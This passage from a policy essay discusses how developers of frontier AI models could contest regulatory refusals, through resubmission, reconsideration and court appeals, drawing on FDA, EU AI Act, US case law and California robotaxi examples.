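In the hospital example, a developer whose safeguards had a real gap should close it and apply again. If the testers mistakenly gave one of the two teams an administrator's password, and the test log shows this, the developer should ask for reconsideration. If the developer accepts the test result but thinks the authority applied a limit meant for public releases to a tool for hospital security staff, it should appeal.

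Choosing the wrong remedy wastes time. A reviewer who may look only at the original file can't approve a repaired model. A developer that resubmits after a mistaken refusal pays for tests it didn't need, and the authority may repeat the mistake with the next applicant. Some developers will resubmit anyway to stay on good terms with the authority. Since a developer may not know at first which remedy it needs, the time limit for an appeal should stop running while the authority reconsiders.

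### Medical devices

The US already has a system of this kind that covers some AI. The FDA regulates as medical devices software products that read scans or heart traces, and many of them reach the market through a route called 510(k), which requires the company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If the FDA finds that it isn't, the company may not sell it on that basis.

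After such a refusal, the company can talk to FDA staff about the faults, collect new data and submit a new application. If it thinks that the FDA misjudged the evidence it already had, it can ask for supervisory review, in which a more senior official looks at the decision again. The time limits are in the U.S. Code's *Agency documentation and review of significant decisions regarding devices*:

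1. The company has 30 days from the decision to request a review.
2. If it asks for a meeting, the FDA must schedule one within 30 days of the request and decide within 30 days after the meeting.
3. Without a meeting, the FDA must decide within 45 days of the request.

These limits do not apply if the FDA refers the case to outside experts. A company that loses can appeal to the next level under the same timetable, but it normally has to go through the lower levels before it reaches the head of the devices centre.

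The company can also request a summary of the FDA's reasons. According to FDA's *Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) Appeals Processes* (2020), the summary should explain the decision, list the literature and standards behind it, and record any staff disagreement whose resolution directly affected the result. It must also explain how the agency applied its duty to ask for no more than the least burdensome evidence. An AI authority could copy these requirements almost unchanged. Knowing that one reviewer would have approved the model, and why, helps a developer decide whether to request reconsideration.

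The reviewing official works from the existing file. Under the rules described in FDA's *Internal Agency Review of Decisions* (2019), if someone presents new data, the matter goes back to the lower level for a fresh evaluation. This keeps resubmission separate from reconsideration and stops a company from holding back its best evidence until the case reaches a senior official who knows less about the product.

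Products with nothing comparable on the market use a separate route called De Novo. The FDA treated De Novo refusals as outside this timetable until Congress added them in 2022, which should help the makers of new kinds of AI device. The statute also lets "any person" request a review, and approvals can be reviewed as well as refusals, so its wording appears to let a patients' group challenge an approval. But the FDA gives its summary of reasons only to the applicant. Anyone else has to file a freedom of information request and will receive a version without the trade secrets, possibly after the 30 days have passed.

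An appeal can reverse an FDA refusal within weeks. HeartBeam makes a heart monitor with software that turns its signals into a standard 12-lead heart trace. In late November 2025, the FDA found the software not substantially equivalent to an existing product. HeartBeam replied that its clinical study had met the agreed goals and that labelling changes could deal with any remaining concerns. Fierce Biotech's *HeartBeam swells on turning FDA rejection into ECG clearance* reports that the company appealed and obtained clearance in just over two weeks, against an official timetable of 60 days. The software may not involve AI, since the company described AI-based screening as later work, but the same procedure covers AI software.

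When the evidence supports some uses of a product but not others, the easiest remedy can be to change the label, which narrows what the maker claims for the product without altering it. Carpenter (2024) notes in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the proposed labelling is an important part of the FDA's premarket review. For a frontier model, the equivalent would be a shorter list of permitted users or tools. Because a label will not deter someone who wants to attack a hospital, this works only if the developer can enforce the list.

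### Refusal letters for drugs

When the FDA has fully reviewed a drug application and won't approve it in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter. The letter lists the deficiencies and, where possible, recommends ways to fix them. The company can resubmit, withdraw the application or ask for a hearing. If it resubmits, the FDA aims to decide within two months when the changes are small and within six when they are large. The second review can be shorter because it concentrates on the deficiencies listed in the letter.

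For decades, the FDA kept most of its letters declining to approve drugs confidential, so companies could describe them as they liked. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2015) compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The releases included only 14 per cent of the letters' statements. Seven letters mentioned higher death rates among people who took the drug, but only one of the matching press releases did. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 old letters, and in September it promised to publish new ones soon after sending them.

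Publishing refusal letters lets patients and investors check a company's account, and lets rivals avoid the same mistakes. Outsiders can also see more easily whether the FDA treats similar applicants alike. The main objection is that the letters contain trade secrets, but the FDA can black these out.

The FDA can also refuse an application before reviewing the drug. Within 60 days of receiving an application, it checks whether it is complete enough to assess, and can refuse to file it if not. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Refuse-to-File Letter for mRNA-based Vaccine BLA* (2026), a law firm's briefing, summarises a study of 2,475 drug applications from 2008 to 2017. The FDA refused to file 98 of them, or 4 per cent. Companies successfully resubmitted 53 of the 98, typically after six months, and the median time from first application to approval was more than two years.

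In 26 per cent of these refusals, the company had ignored explicit advice from the FDA. Advice before the application can therefore prevent some refusals, if the company follows it and the agency doesn't change its position. A company that disagrees with a refusal can insist on a full review of its original application, known as filing over protest. This helps guard against officials who use the completeness check to avoid judging the evidence. But the applicant has to pay a new fee, and the public rarely learns of the dispute, since companies disclosed only 15.5 per cent of these refusals.

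### The reversal on Moderna's flu vaccine

On 3 February 2026, the FDA refused to file Moderna's application for an mRNA flu vaccine. The only reason it gave was that Moderna's main trial had compared the new vaccine with a standard-dose flu shot, although the US recommends stronger ones for people aged 65 and over. The FDA therefore held that the application contained no "adequate and well-controlled" trial. Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's vaccines centre, signed the refusal letter himself. The head of a review office normally signs such letters.

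The FDA's earlier advice had been mixed. CIDRAP's *The FDA refused to review a flu vaccine, contrary to evidence*, an opinion piece by a Stanford doctor, recounts that in April 2024 the agency called the standard-dose comparison "acceptable" in writing but recommended a high-dose one for older people. In August 2025 it warned that the comparison would be a significant issue during the review. Moderna responded with more analyses, including a smaller trial in which its vaccine produced a stronger immune response than a high-dose shot in people aged 65 and over. An administration spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Moderna had put older participants at greater risk by going against FDA career scientists' recommendation.

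Moderna had not followed the recommendation, but it had used a design that the FDA called acceptable. That choice was a poor reason to refuse a full review, in which the FDA could have assessed how much the design weakened the evidence.

By 18 February, after a meeting with Moderna, the FDA had agreed to review the vaccine. CIDRAP's *Double-reverse* reports that Moderna had changed its request to seek full approval for people aged 50 to 64 and accelerated approval for those aged 65 and over, with a further study in the older group. Accelerated approval lets a product reach the market on indirect evidence, such as antibody levels, while the company confirms the benefit. *Key FDA committee unanimously recommends its first vaccine since 2023* (Kim, 2026) reports that the FDA's nine outside advisers unanimously backed the vaccine in June. The FDA approved it on these terms on 5 August.

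This looks like a correction in that the new request answered the objection, and part of the objection still stood. Moderna (2026) explained that the approval for older people was based on the comparison with a high-dose shot, with the disputed trial as supporting evidence. But the original application already included both trials, so the FDA could have suggested the split by age in its first letter or raised it during a normal review.

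There is also evidence that the FDA yielded to pressure. Fierce Biotech's *White House frustration fueled FDA’s Moderna walkback* summarises reports by Politico and CNN, both based on unnamed sources, that President Trump had expressed frustration over the case to the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, shortly before the reversal. It is also unclear whether the agency's scientists supported the refusal. CIDRAP's *FDA reverses course, refuses to review Moderna’s application* cites reporting by STAT, a medical news site, that Prasad had overruled staff who were preparing to review the vaccine. The health department disputed this and said that the staff had reached a "diverse set of conclusions".

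Political pressure can push an agency towards the right answer, so an agency may have yielded even when the outcome is good. An outsider can distinguish yielding from correcting a mistake or responding to new information by asking what changed between the decisions. An authority that has good reason to reverse itself can point to new evidence, a changed application or a mistake in its first decision, and explain why this removes the original objection. The explanation should make sense to someone who has never heard of the president's meeting with Makary. The outsider can also ask whether the technical staff changed their findings and whether another company with the same evidence would get the same answer.

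Moderna's changed application passes only part of this test because the FDA did not explain its reversal. When the agency reversed course, Michael Osterholm, who directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP, said that nobody knew why and that this was part of the problem. The June vote and the August approval support the view that the application deserved a review, but they came too late to have caused the reversal. Most likely, the FDA corrected a bad refusal because politicians pressed it to.

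Makary and Prasad were forced to resign later in 2026 amid disputes that included this one, according to The Straits Times' *US FDA approves first mRNA flu shot from Moderna* (2026). Their successors may hesitate to refuse a product whose maker has powerful friends, even when the evidence is poor. If the FDA had published a reasoned second decision, they would at least know which part of the refusal had been wrong.

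### The EU's AI Act

Some AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk need a certificate from an independent certifier, called a notified body. If the certifier refuses, it must give detailed reasons. If the problem is the training data, the certifier must explain what is wrong with it, and the developer must retrain the system before applying again. The Act also requires an appeal procedure against certifiers' decisions, but it doesn't specify who hears the appeal or how quickly. Many high-risk systems don't go through a certifier, because their developers may assess them themselves.

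The Act treats general-purpose models differently. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The presumption adds duties such as testing and incident reporting but doesn't keep the model off the market. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission may reject arguments that aren't well enough supported.

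The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The developer may ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after any decision to uphold the designation. Each request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. A developer can argue, for example, that better safeguards or newer rivals have made its model less significant. A developer that thinks the Commission misread the original evidence has no new reasons to give and would have to go to court. In the terms used here, the reassessment is a resubmission, and the Act has no formal route for reconsideration of a designation. The six-month wait prevents constant requests, but the developer may have replaced the model by the time it ends.

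### The danger of repeated attempts

Every right to try again also gives unsafe systems another chance to pass. Suppose an unsafe system has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. Over ten independent tests, it has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one, because its chance of failing all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent.

Banning second attempts would be an overreaction, because safe systems can fail by bad luck. Suppose 90 of 100 systems are safe, a safe system passes each test 90 per cent of the time, and developers resubmit without changing anything.

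| Attempts allowed | Safe systems approved, of 90 | Unsafe systems approved, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 89 | 1 |
| 10 | 90 | 4 |

On average, allowing a second attempt results in eight more safe systems being approved, along with half an unsafe one. The next eight attempts together add about one more safe system and three more unsafe ones. An authority can therefore be generous with the first resubmission but should be stricter with later ones.

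Fresh test sets stop a developer from getting its model through by training it on the questions it failed. But they don't prevent a lucky pass, and can make one more likely, because an unchanged model will usually fail the same questions again but may pass a new set by chance. An authority that uses fresh tests should therefore also consider earlier results.

**Disclosure of all attempts** makes this possible. A system that fails on one request in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 requests without a failure. Over ten such tests, it would fail about 30 times in 30,000 requests. An assessor who sees only the one clean test will think the system is safer than it is, and needs all ten results to estimate its failure rate quite accurately. The duty to disclose also has to cover private tests, because otherwise the developer can run nine of the ten before applying for approval.

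**Stricter limits** at each attempt can keep an unsafe system's overall chance of a lucky pass below 5 per cent, however often the developer applies. The authority could allow a 2.5 per cent chance at the first attempt, 1.25 per cent at the second, and halve it each time after that. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the first test would need about 3,700 results without a failure instead of 3,000, and the tenth about 9,900. A very reliable system that failed once in 100,000 requests would still pass the tenth test about 90 per cent of the time.

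Developers will argue that a repaired model is a new system and that the count should start again. This is reasonable if an independent reviewer confirms that the repair removed the fault named in the refusal. Otherwise, a developer could restart the count by changing a few lines of code.

**Waiting periods** limit how many attempts a developer can make, though they don't change the odds of passing any single one. With three months between attempts, an unsafe system gets four attempts a year and has about a 19 per cent chance of passing at least once. A safe system that failed by bad luck also has to wait, which is a serious delay when new models appear every few months. The authority could waive the wait for a first resubmission or for a confirmed repair.

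None of these remedies works if the developer can take the same model to another certifier that doesn't know about the refusal. Under the AI Act, an applicant must declare that it hasn't filed the same application with another certifier, and certifiers must tell one another about the certificates they refuse.

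## Appeal to a tribunal or court

A developer that has repaired its model can apply again, but one that thinks the authority was wrong, and has failed to persuade it, needs a tribunal or court to decide. People whom an approval puts at risk may also want to appeal, though most legal systems make this harder for them. The designers of an appeal process must choose who may appeal, how much of the decision the reviewer may reopen, how far the reviewer defers to the authority's experts, whether the decision stays in force during the appeal, and what the reviewer can order.

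### Who may appeal

A developer that is refused approval can nearly always appeal but may choose not to. When US export controls took Anthropic's Fable out of use in June 2026, Anthropic worked with the government instead of suing. A customer, the legal technology company Legion, whose Canadian staff had lost access, challenged the order (Mondaq, 2026). If the right to appeal had been limited to developers, nobody would have contested it.

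Outsiders challenging an approval in a US federal court must show standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the decision caused and the court could remedy. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors challenged FDA decisions that had made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that they lacked standing because they neither used nor prescribed the drug, so it did not consider whether the FDA's decisions were lawful.

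A small risk to each person can be enough for standing if many people share it. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged a rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The rule raised each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer by about 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly 500,000 members, so two or more of them would probably develop the disease, and the court let the case proceed.

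This reasoning fails for a catastrophe that harms everyone or no one. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 500,000 members, the expected number of deaths is 500, but there is a 99.9 per cent chance that no member is hurt. A judge who asks whether any member will probably suffer an injury would hear the cancer case but dismiss this one.

EU law has a similar gap. Someone who challenges a decision addressed to another party usually has to show that it affects them individually. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from several countries, including Kenya and Fiji, argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak. The Court of Justice held that they had no standing because climate change affects everybody.

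Wider access would protect the people at risk, but it would also let a competitor delay every launch by suing. One compromise is to give a public advocate the legal right to challenge approvals before a specialist tribunal. The constitutional limits on standing bind US federal courts but not tribunals within the executive branch.

### What the reviewer may reopen

In a merits review, the reviewer considers what the right decision is and may substitute it for the original. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal reviews decisions this way, including some on medicines. Merits review protects a developer from a refusal that is lawful but mistaken. Like resubmission, it also gives an unsafe system another chance of approval. Suppose an authority wrongly approves 5 per cent of unsafe systems, and a tribunal would wrongly approve 10 per cent of those the authority refused. If every refused developer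 appeals, 14.5 per cent of unsafe systems are approved. The tribunal could also correct wrong approvals, but only if someone is able to challenge them there.

A legality review is narrower than a merits review. The judge asks only whether the authority had the power to decide, followed the required procedure, considered the relevant evidence and gave reasons that support its conclusion. This prevents a judge with no technical training from releasing a dangerous model on the basis of their own assessment. However, the court may uphold a mistaken refusal because it was reasonable, or overturn a correct one because an official forgot to hold a hearing. For frontier models, courts should review only legality, and any merits review should go to a panel that includes people who can interpret the test results.

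### Deference to experts

Even in a legality review, someone has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In the hospital example, a judge has no good way to check whether 50 groups want to attack or 500. A judge who defers completely lets an official hide a bad reason behind technical language, but one who doesn't defer at all may overrule people who spent months testing the model.

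In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the US Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption, when licensing reactors, that permanently stored waste would release no radiation. The court held that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. This deference can help an authority defend a careless approval as well as a cautious refusal. A judge can reduce that danger, without choosing between experts, by asking the authority to state its uncertainty and answer the main objections.

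### While the case is pending

Because appeals take months or years, the decision about what happens in the meantime can matter more than the judgment. OpenAI released a successor to Astra after about eleven weeks, so a developer that wins its appeal after a year may find that nobody wants to buy its model any more.

A successful appeal can come too late to be of much use. The European Commission prohibited the merger of Schneider Electric, a French manufacturer, with Legrand in 2001. An EU court annulled the prohibition a year later, but by then Schneider had agreed to sell Legrand. Schneider claimed about €1.7 billion in damages and eventually received €50,000.

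Letting the model run during the appeal creates the opposite problem, because a catastrophe could happen before the judge rules. Some laws set a default. An appeal to the board of the EU's chemicals agency suspends the agency's decision, but an appeal to the equivalent board for aviation safety does not. The aviation rule is better for frontier models. If the authority has withdrawn a model from use, suspending that decision puts the model back. If the model has never been approved, suspending the refusal still leaves it without permission, so the court would have to grant provisional approval.

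Where the law sets no default, the party that wants the decision suspended must persuade the court. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales, the US Supreme Court required that party to show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that suspension is in the public interest. The court rejected a looser test that required only a possibility of irreparable harm.

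Before suspending a measure, EU judges require a plausible case, urgency and a balance of interests that favours suspension. In 1999, Pfizer asked the court to suspend a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic in animal feed that the EU feared would breed resistant bacteria. The court's president applied this test and refused, because public health took precedence over Pfizer's losses even though the science was uncertain.

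A third approach multiplies each possible harm by its probability. Judge Richard Posner put it as a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). If *P* is the applicant's chance of winning, the court should grant the request when:

*P* × (harm to the applicant if the court refuses) > (1 − *P*) × (harm to the other side if the court agrees)

The table shows how each test would treat a model with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster.

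| Test | A developer asks to switch a withdrawn model back on | A hospital asks to switch an approved model off |
|---|---|---|
| *Winter* | It must show likely and irreparable harm to itself; the risk of disaster counts against it under the public interest | It will probably fail, because a 1 in 1,000 harm is not "likely" |
| EU | Lost money seldom counts unless the company may not survive; public safety usually prevails | It must have standing and show that serious harm to itself is sufficiently probable |
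| Posner's formula | The size of the disaster can outweigh its low probability | The same comparison applies |

Under *Winter*, a risk great enough to keep a refused model switched off may not be enough to stop an approved one. The formula avoids this inconsistency, but under it a model can run despite a small chance of disaster. In an invented example, a developer has a 60 per cent chance of winning a year-long appeal and would lose $200 million if the model stayed off during it. If the model runs, there is a 1 in 500 chance of a $100 billion disaster, or $200 million in expected harm. The formula multiplies the developer's loss by its chance of winning (0.6 × $200 million = $120 million) and the expected harm by its chance of losing (0.4 × $200 million = $80 million). The first figure is larger, so the model is switched back on.

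The formula discounts the harm from a disaster by the developer's chance of winning. That makes sense only if a win would show that the model is safe, for example because the testers had misread their results. If the developer would win because the authority never gave it a hearing, the model is equally dangerous whoever wins. The court should then compare $120 million with the full $200 million and keep the model off.

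Judges can make the choice easier by deciding cases faster. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, challenged its designation under the EU's digital competition law, and the EU's General Court decided the case in eight months under an expedited procedure. Amazon's challenge to a designation under the Digital Services Act took over two years. A court can also let a withdrawn model run for vetted users only, if the authority's evidence suggests that this would keep the risk within the limit.

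### What the reviewer can order

The court usually sets the decision aside and sends it back to the authority, which may then make the same decision again with better reasons. This frustrates developers but protects the public from a model being deployed only because of a technical error in the refusal. The court should set a deadline for the new decision, because otherwise the authority can delay it indefinitely after losing the appeal.

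Some US courts can also send a flawed decision back to the authority while leaving it in force, after weighing how serious the flaw is against the disruption of setting the decision aside. This remedy suits a poorly reasoned refusal to approve a model that may be dangerous. Ordering the authority to approve the model is the riskiest remedy, and a judge should use it only when the evidence makes any other decision unlawful.

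If a model was wrongly approved, the court can order the developer to switch it off, but it cannot recall weights that the developer has already published. Damages are a poor substitute, because a company could not pay for a catastrophe and the US government is generally immune from claims over discretionary decisions of this kind.

### Judicial review in the United States

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said that an agency must look at the relevant data and connect the facts to its choice. The agency in that case had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because manufacturers planned to fit belts that owners could easily detach. The court ruled against it partly because it had not considered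 requiring airbags alone. An AI authority that refused a general release without considering a restricted one could lose for the same reason.

For 40 years, under a precedent called *Chevron*, US courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find an agency's reading persuasive.

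*Loper Bright* largely preserved courts' deference to agencies on facts. Suppose a statute let an agency block any "frontier model" that posed an "unreasonable risk". A judge would decide whether a small model with powerful tools counts as a frontier model, but would defer to the agency's finding on how often the model helps attackers. Congress can also expressly leave a question to the agency. The judge then checks only that the agency stays within the limits of that delegation and reasons properly.

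Letting judges decide what a statute means protects developers from an official who stretches an old law to cover a new product. But judges may define technical terms badly, or a new danger may fit none of the words Congress chose. At the *Loper Bright* hearing in January 2024, Justice Elena Kagan used AI as an example of a subject on which Congress would want experts to fill the gaps. Since the ruling, Congress has to state that it wants experts to do so. It can also exclude judicial review almost entirely, as it has for many export-control decisions.

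### Whether blocking a model restrains speech

US courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech or publication before it happens, is unconstitutional. If releasing a model counts as speech, the government would have to meet a very demanding standard to block the release, and might lose even with good evidence of danger.

The main precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, so he had to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence. He sued in 1995. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Marilyn Patel held in 1996 that source code is speech, and later that year that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they lacked procedural safeguards.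 Just before the second ruling, the government moved regulation of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. Patel found the new rules unconstitutional too and barred the government from enforcing them against Bernstein, but suspended her order during the appeal.

A Ninth Circuit panel agreed with Judge Patel by two votes to one in May 1999, according to Barnes Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations* (2003). In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the panel called the rules a "prepublication licensing scheme". That September the full court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place, because the government relaxed the rules again. In 2003 Patel dismissed what remained of the case, ruling that Bernstein no longer had standing.

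Bernstein got much of the freedom he wanted but no lasting appeals court ruling. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) complains that the government escaped a ruling by easing its rules whenever a court was about to strike them down. An AI authority could do the same by approving a model just before judgment. US courts can sometimes still decide a case if the government could easily repeat what it did, and a statute on AI approvals could strengthen that power.

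The law professor Peter Junger lost a similar case at first but won on appeal in 2000. *Junger v. Daley* became the leading precedent that computer programs are protected speech, as he explained in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld a judge's ban on distributing a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but allowed the ban because it targeted what the program did.

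No court has settled whether model weights count as speech, and Legion's suit did not raise the question. People can read source code and learn from it, but weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads. According to SAN (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein sees no reason to protect the distribution of weights automatically, although he distinguishes them from research papers and readable code. A developer can reply that a model produces language and that choosing how it answers resembles editing. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction against the Defense Department in 2026 on a free-speech claim, but in that case the judge thought the government had probably retaliated against the company for its views.

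The closest precedent for a case about catastrophic danger is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). A magazine planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, based largely on public sources. The judge stopped publication because he considered the risk of contributing to nuclear war by wrongly allowing it worse than wrongly restricting the magazine's freedom to publish. He gave great weight to a harm he couldn't show was probable. Six months later a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on his reasoning.

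A legislature can prepare for the possibility that courts will treat model weights as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), on film censorship, the US Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, to go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film, and to prove its case there. An AI statute with short deadlines and fast court review would be easier to defend under that precedent. Putting the burden of proof on the authority would be harder to accept, because for dangerous models it is better to put that burden on the developer.

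### Judicial review in the European Union

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce its risks, restrict it, or withdraw it from the market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The developer has a right to be heard before the Commission acts. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow a response. Before taking other measures, it must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency the Commission can skip this step, but it must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards. This seems the right balance when a model might do serious damage within ten days.

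A developer has two months to challenge a Commission decision, including a designation of its model as a systemic risk, before the General Court. It can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Both courts review legality, and on complex technical questions they look for a manifest error. The Court of Justice held in *Commission v. Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, that even under this standard judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion.

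The 2002 judgment in Pfizer's case shows how this works when the danger is uncertain. The court upheld the EU's ban on the antibiotic even though the EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk from it. Public authorities may act before a risk is proven, and may depart from expert advice if they give reasons of comparable quality, but they can't rely on a purely hypothetical danger. The Commission could probably defend a restriction based on a few successful test attacks, but not one based only on an imagined scenario.

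The EU courts have much more power over fines than over safety measures. They can cancel, reduce or increase a fine imposed under the AI Act, so a developer that appeals takes a small risk of paying more. In 2007 they raised a fine on the chemicals company BASF by €54,000. They can't rewrite a safety measure, so if they annul an order to withdraw a model, the Commission has to make a new decision.

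Outsiders have a weaker position. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission about its developer, but someone who is only worried about the model would struggle to challenge a decision to leave it on the market.

### San Francisco's robotaxis

San Francisco's dispute over driverless taxis is an unusually complete example of an appeal against an approval. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers.

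On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge fares for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. City officials objected that driverless cars had blocked buses and got in the way of emergency crews, citing almost 600 incidents. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) found that Waymo had met the programme's requirements, including a reasonable plan for passenger safety.

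The City of San Francisco asked the CPUC to suspend both approvals while it sought a rehearing. Its motion on Cruise relied on the principle that a strong showing on one factor lowers what is needed on the others, which suits a severe but uncertain harm better than *Winter* does. But its motion on Waymo acknowledged that the city had to give specific facts demonstrating irreparable harm. The approvals stayed in force. A suspension might have achieved little, since both companies could already offer free driverless rides around the clock, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). It would have stopped the fares and perhaps slowed fleet growth.

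**Cruise's suspension.** On 2 October 2023 a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two reasons for stopping Cruise's commercial service on 24 October: the cars were not safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. At a meeting the day after the accident, officials had seen a video that ended at the first stop, and Cruise had not mentioned the dragging.

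A report that Cruise later commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that staff had meant to show the whole video but connection problems had probably interfered. It also found that staff had failed to mention the dragging. A hearing could have examined this dispute. Cruise had five days to request one, and the DMV had to hold it within 21 days of the request. The suspension would have stayed in force throughout.

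The order came with a second form, which a company that had repaired the fault could use to apply for reinstatement. A company that disputed the facts could ask for a hearing. The suspension had no end date, and under California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), reinstatement depended on Cruise meeting the department's requirements. Cruise never recovered its driverless permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

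San Francisco challenged the Waymo approval in the state Court of Appeal in December 2023 and lost on 14 January 2025. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* explains that the court would reverse the CPUC only if no reasonable person could have reached its conclusions. The judges accepted that the CPUC could focus on passengers and leave road safety to the DMV, which knew far more about it. They also found that Waymo's incidents had been few and relatively minor. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025) reports that the city argued driverless cars crash more often than human drivers, but the court rejected its figure as an extrapolation from limited data.

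The city also objected too late. In a general 2020 decision that nobody challenged, the CPUC had chosen to focus on passengers, and the court wouldn't reopen that choice in a case about one permit. People who expect to object to AI approvals should therefore contest the criteria when the authority adopts them.

The DMV suspended Cruise 11 weeks after the CPUC's vote, while the court ruled on Waymo 17 months after the vote and about 13 months after the city went to court. When a danger develops quickly, a regulator that keeps watching and can suspend at once protects the public better than an appeal. The city was right to worry about Cruise, but that doesn't show the court was wrong about Waymo, which had a better record.

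Waymo kept growing during the litigation. Los Angeles argued that the CPUC should have waited for the San Francisco case before letting the company expand there, but the CPUC denied its request for a rehearing. In August 2026, CPUC staff approved a further expansion across parts of Northern and Southern California (CPUC, 2026).

Courts may now examine the CPUC's legal reasoning more closely. In *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Commission* (2025), a case about payments for customers' solar power, the Supreme Court of California rejected the unusually strong deference that a lower court had given the CPUC's reading of a statute. Much of the Waymo ruling rested on facts and policy, so the city might have lost under the new approach too.

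California has since changed its rules in ways that address several of the city's complaints. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must submit a safety case and complete 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones. Emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains. From July 2028, a separate law will penalise companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies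 if their vehicles block first responders* (2026).

The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size, locations or speed, or keep its cars off the road in bad weather, without suspending the whole service. An official who can choose a smaller restriction has less reason to wait for evidence that justifies a complete stop.

The CPUC has also simplified reinstatement. According to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026), the CPUC decided on 3 December 2026 that if it suspended a company only because the DMV had done so, the DMV's reinstatement can be enough to restore the CPUC permit, unless a passenger safety question remains. This spares a company from proving the same repair twice, but makes the public more dependent on the DMV being right.

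## A worked case: the US government's interventions of 2026

When the federal government took Anthropic's Fable 5 out of use on 12 June 2026, it had no published rules to apply to frontier models, unlike California's regulators when they stopped Cruise. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that promised developers a voluntary review.

### The order of 2 June

Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models in May but called off the signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The May draft gave the government 90 days with a new model, and an earlier draft would reportedly have made the review compulsory. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* explains that the version he signed cut the period to 30 days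 and made participation voluntary for developers.

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register, directs several agencies to build "a classified benchmarking process" for cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Because the benchmark is secret, a developer has to ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may submit it for review. The developer may also "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access, which gives officials a say in who gets the model first.

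The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but the disclaimer limits only what the section on frontier models authorises. A later clause preserves every power agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department already had power over exports. The order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer can't sue on the ground that the reviewers ignored it.

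### From release to shutdown and back

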